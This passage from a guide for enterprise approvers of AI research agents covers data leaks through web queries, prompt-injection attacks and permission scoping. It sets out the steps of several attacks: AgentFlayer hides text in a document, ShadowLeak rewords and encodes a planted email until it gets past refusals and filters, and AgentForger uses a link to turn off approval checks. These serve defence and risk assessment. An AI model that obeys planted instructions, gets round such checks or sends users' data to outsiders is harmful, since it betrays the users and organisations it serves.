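A GPT-4 model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1 on several measures. With the research agent GPT Researcher, the reconstructions scored 0.77 for the purpose of the request and about 0.74 for the type of source it needed, but only 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer could often tell that someone was comparing treatments for a medical condition, but would be less certain which condition. Small differences mean little because the scores come from a model and cover only 20 test prompts.

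Hiding some of the traffic didn't help much. When the observer saw only 40% of the domains, the score for purpose was still 0.77, and it fell to 0.61 at 10%. Running five decoy requests alongside the real one lowered the score to 0.57 but used more traffic and computing. Cutting the number of domains to a tenth hardly changed the quality of the agent's report, so visiting fewer sites may be a defence that uses fewer resources than decoys.

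An observer can also build a profile of a user over several sessions. Jeong and colleagues simulated a week of research for synthetic personas from an existing dataset, each with 32 traits. The model inferred up to 19 of those traits with high accuracy. Some prompts mentioned the persona's traits directly, which made the task easier than it might be with real users.

These results depend on the observer being able to read domain names, which a VPN or encrypted lookups can prevent or make harder. They also apply mainly to agents that browse from the customer's own network. The researchers ran five prompts through OpenAI's Deep Research API, and the domain lists revealed about as much as those from GPT Researcher. But that browsing happens on OpenAI's side, where the customer's internet provider can't watch it. A company that moves research to a local agent to keep data away from a chatbot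 provider therefore exposes its browsing to its internet provider instead.

Hosted agents still leave a pattern in the encrypted traffic between the user and the service. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used packet sizes and timing to tell 50 agents apart with 86.7% accuracy. They also guessed simulated users' occupations from the mix of agents each one used. The correct occupation group, out of 12, was among their three guesses in 73.9% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%, based on the agents they said they preferred. Traffic patterns reveal much less than a search query, since they identify the kind of tool and perhaps the kind of user, but not the contents of a memo.

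Website operators can also learn from an agent's choices. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that browsing behaviour can signal private information even when no request contains sensitive text.

### Making an estimate for a planned deployment

A company can apply the benchmark's three tests to its own work. The approver picks research tasks that staff actually run, replaces the most sensitive facts with harmless stand-ins, and copies the web queries in order. This is fairly easy with Copilot because Microsoft logs the exact queries for administrators. A colleague who doesn't know the project then reads only the queries and answers three questions: What was the agent researching? Can you answer these specific questions about our documents? What else would you say is true of the company?

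The Norvane query alone fails all three tests. It reveals that the company is looking for another supplier, answers the question of when the contract ends, and supports the unprompted claim that the company is dropping Norvane. Most queries will be less blatant, so the colleague should judge whole runs rather than single lines.

A small sample can rule out only high leakage rates. If 20 independent runs show no leak, the true rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a low rate can make a leak likely over many runs. At the privacy-trained model's 6.5% rate, a team that ran 20 separate tasks would have about a 74% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.935²⁰ ≈ 0.74). At the released model's 34.0% rate, a leak would be almost certain.

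The approver should also consider how much harm each leak could do. A query that reveals interest in temperature loggers may not matter, while one that reveals an unannounced acquisition could be serious even if it happens once in a thousand runs. For tasks that could expose something that sensitive, a low average leak rate doesn't justify letting the same run read the documents and search the web.

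## Judging the risk from instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages

Accidental leaks expose whatever data the research happens to need. An attacker who plants instructions where the agent reads them can choose which data to take and have it sent to an address they control. Such a leak usually does more harm, but it takes several steps, and a defence at any one of them can stop it.

### From planted text to leak

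Suppose someone wants to know what the company in the Norvane example pays its suppliers. The attack would take five steps:

1. Delivery: the attacker sends the analyst an email containing instructions for an AI agent, perhaps in text too small or pale for a person to notice.
2. Retrieval: the analyst asks for a supplier brief, and the agent's mailbox search brings up the planted email along with the genuine ones.
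3. Obedience: the agent treats the planted instructions as part of its task.
4. Collection: the agent looks up the prices in the mailbox or another connected source.
5. Transmission: the agent makes a request that contains the prices and that the attacker can read.

The analyst only has to ask an ordinary question, which is why security researchers call such attacks zero-click.

Published success rates usually measure attacks in which the planted text is already in front of the model. The chance that a particular email leads to data theft is lower, because the email also has to arrive and the agent has to find it. But attackers can easily improve their odds by using words that common searches will match or by writing to many employees.

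### AgentFlayer: a document that leaked through an image

Zenity Labs' August 2025 demonstration, *AgentFlayer*, uses an ordinary ChatGPT conversation with Google Drive connected. The attacker gives the victim a harmless-looking document with instructions hidden in tiny white type. The victim uploads it to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

The hidden text told ChatGPT to forget the summary and help a developer who was about to miss a deadline. ChatGPT searched the victim's Google Drive for API keys, the credentials that programs use to access services, and put them in the web address of an image. When the victim's browser loaded the image, the request delivered the keys without anyone clicking on anything.

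The researchers' first attempt failed because ChatGPT checked each image's address before displaying the image, and it rejected their server. They then moved the image to a well-known cloud storage service, which passed the check and let them log requests for their files. Checking a site's reputation gives weak protection if anyone can rent space on the site.

Zenity Labs doesn't say whether or when OpenAI closed this bypass. OpenAI's later Safe Url mechanism checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation, which seems a better test than whether the host is well known.

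Zenity Labs points out that a malicious employee could also plant instructions in every document they can edit, so a document store may be unsafe even if no outsider can write to it.

### ShadowLeak: an email that leaked from OpenAI's servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* targeted deep research itself, with Gmail and web browsing switched on. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about the process for a new employee. One email, from the personnel department, contained an employee's name and home address. Another, from the attacker, looked like a follow-up about a restructuring. The agent read both, then opened a page on the attacker's server with the employee's details in the URL. ChatGPT didn't ask the user for approval or show anything unusual.

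Radware needed several attempts to get this far. The first email told the agent to send personal data to an outside address, and the agent refused. It also refused when the email claimed that the user had requested the transfer.

The researchers then noticed that the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it. ChatGPT displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them work out what to change. They told the agent to use its page-opening tool and blamed failed attempts on connection problems. Some requests then reached their server, but often without the personal data.

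The final version had the agent encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. Radware thinks this worked because the model encoded the data before a later layer checked the request, so that layer received only a seemingly meaningless string of characters.

By then the email read like an office procedure. It claimed that the agent had permission, that the attacker's server was a compliance service, that the data was public, and that the report would be incomplete without this step. Framing a stranger's demand for personal data as a compliance check makes it look like part of the job the user assigned instead of an attack. That probably explains much of the difference in results, but Radware changed several things along the way and didn't test them separately. Disguise alone wasn't enough, since the version posing as a user request had failed.

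Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its account that month and later found the related ZombieAgent flaws.

### Why the company's network can't see it

In AgentFlayer, a client-side leak, the user's device sent the data, while in ShadowLeak, a service-side leak, the chatbot provider's servers sent it.

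| | AgentFlayer | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Uploaded document | Email |
| Data taken | API keys in Google Drive | Name and address in Gmail |
| What sent the data out | The user's browser | OpenAI's servers |
| Limits on the destination | An address check, which the researchers bypassed | None that Radware observed |
| Could the company's network controls see the request? | Yes, in principle | No |
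| Fix | No date given | Early August 2025 |

Many companies route their employees' web traffic through a gateway that can log or block requests. A client-side leak goes through this gateway too, but the AgentFlayer request would have looked like an ordinary image loading from a familiar cloud service.

In ShadowLeak, the private data travelled from Google to OpenAI through the connector, and then from OpenAI to the attacker. Neither transfer crossed the company's network, which carried only the encrypted traffic between the user and ChatGPT. Blocking the attacker's domain on the company's firewall and on every laptop would therefore not have stopped the leak.

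The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes Radware's researchers as saying that a business customer would find attacks like ShadowLeak nearly impossible to detect. The planted email stays in the mailbox, but someone would have to know to look for it. Otherwise, the customer depends on the provider's safeguards and records.

A company can also filter incoming email before the agent reads it, for example by removing invisible text. Radware recommends this but considers it far less effective against attacks like ShadowLeak. Attackers don't always need to hide the text, because the agent may read the email before any person does.

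### Did ShadowLeak work every time or half the time?

Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a 50% success rate for an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025. OpenAI doesn't name Radware, but the email and the user's prompt match those in Radware's account.

Neither company says how many runs it made. If the true rate were 50%, three successes in a row would happen about one time in eight, but ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless Radware ran very few tests.

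The companies may have tested different emails. Radware had several working versions and published one as an example. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested five paraphrases of another attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

OpenAI may also have tested on a different date, with different safeguards, or with a different mailbox. The two companies may have counted successes differently too. Some of Radware's earlier emails produced a request without the personal data, which one tester might count as a success and another as a failure. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right.

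Even the lower success rate, 50%, would have been bad enough for an approver in 2025. An attacker whose email came up in three separate runs would have had about an 88% chance of at least one success, assuming the runs were independent.

### Why the model obeys

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why chatbots can follow hidden instructions. Chatbots label each piece of text by its role, such as a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. A web page's label should lead the model to treat the page as information and never as an order. According to the paper, the model instead judges where text comes from largely by how it sounds.

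To test this, they put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to text whose style did not match its label. When they labelled a model's reasoning as a user's message, the classifier rated it 85% likely to be reasoning and 2% likely to be from the user.

This confusion also predicted leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In another test, an agent with access to a secrets file had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command. Ordinary commands almost always failed, except on one small model. Adding fake reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

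These attacks targeted OpenAI models from 2025, so the rates are out of date. But the explanation fits ShadowLeak, where the email that worked sounded like part of the user's assignment.

### A study from 2025

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could open web pages and search a company knowledge base containing a secret about an invented Project Alpha. The user asked the agent to summarize a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server.

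The researchers used 89 attack templates in 12 versions each, for 1,068 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time against xAI's Grok 4 and 29.1% against Inception's Mercury, while several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, never leaked the secret. A model's resistance was not clearly linked to its size. Rall and colleagues attribute OpenAI's strong results to training on conflicting instructions.

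Disguising the attack made it less effective. The unaltered templates succeeded more than 12% of the time, and the more a disguise changed the text, the less often the model followed the attack's instructions. But the tested agent had no protection beyond the model itself. In a real product, a disguise might get the attack past a filter that would catch the plain version.

The researchers ran each version once, and they sent the agent straight to the planted page, so the figures leave out the retrieval step. The templates were also fairly blatant. A model that scored 0% refused those attacks but might still fall for a subtler one.

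### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim tested that possibility in August 2026. Their agent also had to summarise a web page. The agent held a fake secret and was told not to send it anywhere except one trusted address. Its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing could leak. The researchers ran each task with a clean page and a poisoned one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page but tried to send it to an untrusted address with the poisoned one.

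GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials covering ten kinds of openly worded attack. The researchers then reworded the request, for example by presenting the secret as a technical detail that the request required. Two of these versions worked on GPT-4o every time, and the full set of eight, including an unaltered control, worked 40% of the time. Rewording also greatly increased leaks in four of the other five models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which had already leaked in 26% of trials with the openly worded attacks.

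Removing the confidentiality rule raised GPT-4o's leak rate on the reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the attacks work because the model follows what looks like a routine step without treating it as disclosure, not because they persuade it to drop the rule. This agrees with the explanation from Ye and colleagues.

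An attacker who tried three random paraphrases of one effective attack had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. Inventing a new attack was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 new ones, and none worked in 130 trials. One working example is therefore valuable to other attackers, who can reword it with little effort.

### Which defences held

Rahman and Kim also compared defences. Lower figures are better, and each row compares the same kinds of attack with and without the defence.

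| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing on the secret "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| Rule that only names specific ways of passing it on | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Separate input channel for web text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a training method against injection | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Outgoing filter that looks for the exact secret | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 50.0% |
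| Outgoing filter that also decodes, tested on unfamiliar codes | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| List of permitted destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate models for planning and for reading web text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

The last two defences worked because they don't depend on recognising an attack. The list blocks every destination that isn't on it, whatever the request contains. In the last row, the planner holds the secret, but only the reader, which has no access to it, sees the web page. The researchers mention that the planner still slipped once in 100 trials. Both defences also have drawbacks. The list blocks legitimate requests to other sites, which make up most of open web research.

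Neither SecAlign nor a separate channel came close to stopping these leaks. The middle rows don't show that either defence made the leaks worse, because the differences from the undefended model are within the variation between runs. SecAlign did stop the kind of attack it was designed for.

The limits of the two outgoing filters explain why Radware's encoded data got through. A filter that looks for a name or password will miss it in another form, and even one that can decode five encodings will miss data in any other encoding.

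The broad rule worked well, but it relies on the model applying "in any form" to wording that is new to it. The rule is easy to add to the instructions, though it shouldn't be the only protection.

Rahman and Kim tested a separate model that checked web pages for planted instructions, and it flagged all 80 reworded attack pages and no clean ones. This seems to contradict OpenAI, which says that such filters, often sold as AI firewalls, don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie without the context. The difference may be because Rahman and Kim told their detector what kinds of leak to look for, and their attackers didn't try to fool it. They describe its perfect score as an upper limit. An approver considering such a filter should ask how it did against attacks written to evade it.

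GPT-4o and the other models in the study were old by August 2026. The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none succeeded in 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%. The researchers couldn't tell what had stopped the attacks, and they tested without a connector, so the result doesn't cover the setup that ShadowLeak exploited.

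### How current models score

Vendors have made a lot of progress since ShadowLeak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks therefore fell from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train the model and to test it, so these results may overstate how well the model would resist unfamiliar attackers.

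The same document includes a tougher test, run with the AI security testing company Gray Swan, that used 1,810 attacks collected in public contests. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered coding, computer use and tool use, rather than deep research specifically. OpenAI has retired its own "Connectors" injection test because recent models do so well on it. Buyers can therefore no longer compare new models on the test that sounds closest to their own case.

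Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models from many developers and keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model. A company that builds its own research agent on an open model to keep data in-house may therefore be much easier to attack.

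PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding risks, but its results broadly agree with Gray Swan's:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
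| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top few models with confidence. The attacks also include ransomware and tampering, so the figures don't measure data theft alone.

An approver should find out which model the research mode runs on, because vendors may use different models for different features and a menu that says only "Deep research" doesn't identify the model. The choice of model affects the risk: in OpenAI's internal test, Gray Swan's and PromptArmor's, attacks succeeded at least three times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra.

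### Attackers can try again

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If 100 planted emails each reached a research run, and each had the 0.21% chance implied by OpenAI's internal test, the chance of at least one success would be about 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a product's other safeguards may stop a request even after the model follows the planted instructions. But a determined attacker would learn from each failure, as Radware did.

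Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show that the risk depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

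The labs also use different tests and report them differently, so their headline numbers are hard to compare. When VentureBeat compared four labs in June 2026, it found that Anthropic's tests included 129 browser environments, while OpenAI relied on its internal connectors test.

A perfect score may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack yet. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, whose logging-server test exposed the Linear leak, then designed an attack specifically for that system, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. His website led the agent to run his code through a series of reasonable-looking steps, without ever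 telling it to do anything harmful.

That route depends on a coding agent's ability to run programs, so it may not work on deep research. But the firm's 720 failed attacks still provided very little evidence about an attack that wasn't among them.

Public contests come closer to real conditions because people can adapt their attacks. In one contest, described by Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and each model was compromised by at least some of them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in the contest paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, that an attack can succeed without leaving any sign in the agent's final answer. A manager who checks only the finished supplier brief could approve it without knowing that the agent also sent the price list to a stranger.

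### Demonstrations and known thefts

AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by security companies, not known thefts of customer data. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company hadn't seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak in a real attack. OpenAI confirmed that it had received the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't say in its published statement whether it had searched its records for earlier attacks.

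The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none. ShadowLeak worked until early August 2025, and a customer whose data leaked that way would have had little chance of noticing. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail, but it doesn't separate researchers' attempts from criminals', so its statement doesn't help estimate how often criminals try.

The test results can't fill that gap. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, they measure how often test attacks succeed, not the probability of a breach in production. An approver can use them to choose between models, but multiplying them by the number of research runs doesn't give an annual risk. It's more useful to ask what an attacker could take with one successful email. For the analyst in the Norvane example, that would be everything in the mailbox, the document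 store and the customer database that the agent could read during the run.

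## Limiting what the agent may read and do

Permission scoping means limiting which sources, records and actions the agent may use, for whom and for how long. An attacker who plants an email can only steal what the agent can open, so narrower access reduces the damage even when the model follows the email's instructions. It also prevents some accidental leaks, because the agent can't put a memo into a web search if it never read the memo.

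The settings are in at least two places, the chatbot's admin console and each linked service's admin console. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* treats the service's approval, the permissions granted and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks. Different people often manage these settings, so the approver should find out early who can change each one.

### Which connectors the workspace has

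A workspace is the company's shared account with the chatbot provider. In ChatGPT Business workspaces, apps are on by default, so the approver starts by turning off every app not listed in the inventory. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, but a new workspace starts with a selected set of apps on.

When an app is turned off, the plugin that contains it may stay installed while the part that needs the app stops working. A list of installed plugins therefore doesn't show what the agent can reach.

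These settings don't help if an analyst links a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI Support to block such links for a list of apps that includes Gmail, Outlook, SharePoint and Slack. The block applies only to new connections, so someone has to find and remove the old ones. Anthropic offers owners of Enterprise plans a similar restriction.

A separate ChatGPT setting, Manage domains, controls which accounts people may connect in the company's workspace. For example, it can stop an analyst from adding a private Gmail account. If the administrator leaves the list of permitted domains empty, people can connect accounts from any domain.

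### Who may use them

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists this feature for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On the Business plan, an administrator can only turn an app on or off for everyone.

In OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu workspaces, roles also control who can use deep research. A company could give sales staff access to the customer database and analysts access to deep research, without giving anyone both. In Claude, Research needs web search, so users whose role lacks web search can't run it.

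Claude's custom roles, which require an Enterprise plan, apply only to members whose role is set to "Custom", so a strict role has no effect on anyone left on the standard "User" role. If a member belongs to groups with different custom roles, Anthropic applies the more permissive setting for each tool. The organisation-wide policy for each tool limits what any role can grant, so it is the place to block anything that nobody should use. Administrators can check the combined permissions of a member with custom roles under "View effective role".

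Administrators of the linked service can also limit access. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector needs approval from a Claude owner and a Microsoft administrator. Anthropic explains how the administrator can restrict which employees may sign in through it.

Some organisations also ask for a reason before giving access. Chico State provides the Microsoft connectors only to people who have filed a request with a documented use case, according to its page *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*. This takes more work, but it records why each person has access, which makes later reviews easier.

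### What permission to read mail covers

When a user connects a mailbox through OAuth, the chatbot asks for named permissions called scopes. The token it receives works only for those scopes. Google offers several for Gmail:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Full mailbox access | Reading, writing, sending and permanently deleting all mail |
| `gmail.modify` | The same, except for immediate permanent deletion |
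| `gmail.readonly` | Viewing messages and settings |
| `gmail.metadata` | Viewing labels and headers, but not the text of messages |

With full access to Gmail, a misled agent could email a price list to a stranger and then delete the sent message. With `gmail.readonly`, it couldn't send or delete email, but it could still read every message in the mailbox and put the prices in a web search. With `gmail.metadata`, it could learn who is negotiating with whom, but not the prices in the messages.

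None of Google's Gmail scopes limits an app to mail with one label or from the last 90 days. The `gmail.labels` scope only lets an app see and edit the labels themselves. A narrow mail permission therefore restricts what the agent can do with the mailbox much more than how much of it the agent can read.

In August 2026, OpenAI listed `gmail.modify` as the scope ChatGPT requests for Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, users must approve every permission requested for a Google app or leave that app unconnected. An administrator can turn off sending in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's access token would probably still permit it, so the company would be relying on OpenAI's software, not Google's, to block sending.

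Microsoft divides mail access more finely. The permissions listed in OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* include `Mail.Read` for reading, `Mail.ReadWrite` for changes and `Mail.Send` for sending. An administrator can disable every action that needs `Mail.Send` and then leave that permission out of the access request to Microsoft. Microsoft will then refuse to send email for ChatGPT, even if something goes wrong in ChatGPT. If the company has already granted the permission, an administrator must revoke it in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's service for managing sign-ins and access.

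The Outlook app can also request `Mail.Read.Shared`, which covers shared mailboxes. A company should leave this permission out unless the research needs those mailboxes, because a shared purchasing or complaints mailbox receives a lot of mail from strangers.

### Why the user's own permissions are not enough

Google promises in *What controls Gemini's access to Workspace data* that Gemini, like Claude, can open only what the user can open, and OpenAI promises the same for ChatGPT. But an employee's access has to cover a whole job, and a single research task needs only a small part of that access.

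Employees can also open files that nobody meant them to see. Suppose someone in the personnel department saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that is open to all staff. It may cause no trouble for years, because nobody knows it's there. But a research agent searches by content, so a question about labour costs could easily bring it up. The permission check allows this because the user has access, and the agent can then use the salaries in its next web search.

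A company can measure over-sharing before it connects the document store. Someone creates a test account with the access of a new employee and searches for 20 sensitive terms, such as "salary", "termination" and "password". The document owners then check whether a new employee should be able to open the first 10 results for each term. If 30 of the 200 results are files that a new employee shouldn't be able to open, the rate is 15%. This rate covers only the files that sensitive searches bring up, so it's a better guide to what an agent is likely to find than the share of all files that are too open.

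The best fix is to correct a file's sharing settings in the document store, because this protects it from curious colleagues as well as from every chatbot. Owners of especially sensitive Google Drive files can also block downloading, copying and printing, which prevents Gemini from reading the files even for users who have access. Google describes this effect only for Gemini, so the block may not stop other agents.

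ChatGPT Enterprise has further content limits, where OpenAI has enabled them. Several use sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to files or messages:

- **Google Drive:** administrators can allow or block whole shared drives and, separately, everyone's My Drive. They can't exclude single folders, files or labels.
- **SharePoint:** they can allow or block site collections, which are groups of related sites, and exclude files by sensitivity label.
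- **Microsoft Teams:** they can block teams by group or label, but blocking a team doesn't block ordinary chats between people.
- **Outlook:** they can exclude messages by label. ChatGPT doesn't check labels inside attached files, so a confidential attachment to an unlabelled message can still get through.

In Google Drive, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, whereas clearing the lists in Teams removes the restriction. OpenAI advises administrators to save each change and then test it with one permitted item and one restricted item.

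SharePoint limits also depend on OpenAI's software. According to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*, live search doesn't support `Sites.Selected`, the Microsoft permission that limits an app to chosen sites. Live search requires `Sites.Read.All` and `Files.Read.All`, which cover everything the signed-in user can open. OpenAI then restricts search to the company's list of allowed sites.

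### Which actions to allow

Deep research uses only read actions, but ordinary chats use the same connection and other agents can too, so the approver should also decide which write actions to allow. Most companies can turn write actions off at first and turn them on when a team shows a need. In its training course for administrators, Anthropic recommends that the person responsible for the data approve each write permission. The course's fictional company, Pluto, gives every group read-only access to its drive and wiki, and lets only engineers write to the ticket tracker.

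In ChatGPT, administrators can enable read and write actions separately for many apps. They can also choose what happens when a developer adds an action later. "Disable new actions" is the safest choice for a private source, but it doesn't change existing actions.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* grades apps and actions by the risk that an attacker could use them to steal data:

| App or action | Risk | Reasoning |
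|---|---|---|
| Any read or write action in an untrusted app | High | The company has no good reason to rely on whoever runs the app |
| Write action in a trusted app, if outsiders might see the result | High | The change itself can carry data to an attacker |
| Write action in a trusted app, if only trusted people can see the result | Medium | It still creates a side effect, so the company must be sure who can see it |
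| Read action in a trusted app | Medium | It changes nothing, but it can supply the data an attacker wants |
| Search of an indexed copy | Medium | It avoids some live requests, but can still expose sensitive content |

OpenAI grades read actions in untrusted apps as high risk, probably because the app's operator receives every search query. OpenAI doesn't explain the grading itself, beyond its advice to enable only trusted apps. In the supplier brief, the rating firm's server would be high risk until someone had checked the firm, even though the agent only looks things up there.

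A write action's risk grade depends on who can see the result. A comment on an internal ticket is usually medium risk, but it is high risk if a supplier can also read the ticket. Administrators who can't tell who will see the result should treat the action as high risk.

None of the grades is low, and even the medium ones may understate the risk in deep research. OpenAI wrote them for people using Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests and turns deep research off. An agent that reads a mailbox in that mode has few ways to send the contents out. In deep research, it can usually also search the web, so an approver should treat "medium" as the minimum risk.

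An indexed copy is a version of the company's files that the chatbot provider stores and searches. In a live call, the chatbot sends its query to the linked service instead. OpenAI still grades indexed copies, but its admin guide said in early December 2026 that synced sources were no longer available, so most approvers won't have a choice between the two. The September version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warned that limits on the index might not restrict live actions. Anyone who set such limits before the change should check that equivalent limits now apply to the live app.

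### How long access lasts

Users often connect an app for one task and then forget it. In Microsoft apps, the `offline_access` permission keeps the connection open without a new sign-in for every request. A mailbox that an analyst linked for one report in March may therefore still be accessible to the agent in December.

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, someone has to disconnect the account to end this access; changing the app's settings isn't enough. Other accounts connected to the same app can stay active, and old chats and saved files remain until someone deletes them.

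AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, shows why forgotten connections matter. Employees build these assistants by describing what they want, and the assistants can use connected apps and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that an attacker could put instructions in a link to the agent builder, which carried them out as soon as the page opened. The victim had to click the link while logged in, have access to Workspace Agents, and have at least one connected app.

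In the demonstration, the builder then did the following without asking the victim anything:

1. It created an agent and attached apps that the victim had already connected, including Outlook.
2. It turned off the approval step for Outlook actions.
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run about every five minutes.

The attacker could now email new tasks to the victim's mailbox, and the agent would carry them out and send back the results. This continued after the victim had closed the page.

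No new permission screen appeared, because the victim had already authorised the apps for ordinary use. The victim had agreed to let ChatGPT read the mailbox but could not control which ChatGPT feature would later use that access. Similarly, an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the product could use a connection that someone made for deep research.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), published on 23 July, says OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody had detected any abuse. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound serious, but the quick fix suggests that OpenAI also considered this one serious.

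Linking fewer services would have limited the damage. If the victim had linked only a document store, the forged agent would have had no mailbox for receiving tasks or sending results. Stricter approval settings would have helped less, because the attacker's instructions could change them.

Each connection should have an end date, and the analyst or an administrator should disconnect it then. For a supplier brief, that could be the day the analyst delivers the report. The company should also revoke the permission in the linked service once nobody needs it.

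A company can manage access to some Claude connectors through its identity provider, the system that handles employee sign-ins. This makes it easier to remove access when someone leaves. However, everyone in the chosen group gets the connector automatically at first login, including people who would never have connected it themselves, so the group should be small.

### How the vendors' controls compare

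The vendors offer controls of different kinds, and similar names can hide different effects:

| Product | Who can use a source | Which records it can reach | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Roles on Enterprise and Edu; everyone or nobody on Business | What the connected account can open, less any blocked drives, sites, teams or labels | Assuming that an empty list always blocks access |
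| Claude | Custom roles on Enterprise | What the member can open, less any blocked Microsoft sensitivity labels | Adding a strict role to someone who also has a loose one |
| Gemini | Separate admin settings for the Gemini app and for Gemini inside other Google services | What the user can open, less files that the owner has barred from download | Changing the setting for the wrong product |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Everyone, nobody or selected users, for each connected source | What the source's own permissions and the company's labels allow | Assuming that a label setting for Office apps covers every agent |

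Google's settings are probably the easiest to confuse. Deep Research in the Gemini app can read Gmail, Drive and Google Chat, according to Thurrott's *Gemini Deep Research Can Now Access Google Workspace Data*. The Gemini app has its own setting for access to Workspace data. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes separate switches that turn off each of those services as a source for a department or group, but they apply only to Gemini inside services such as Gmail and Docs.

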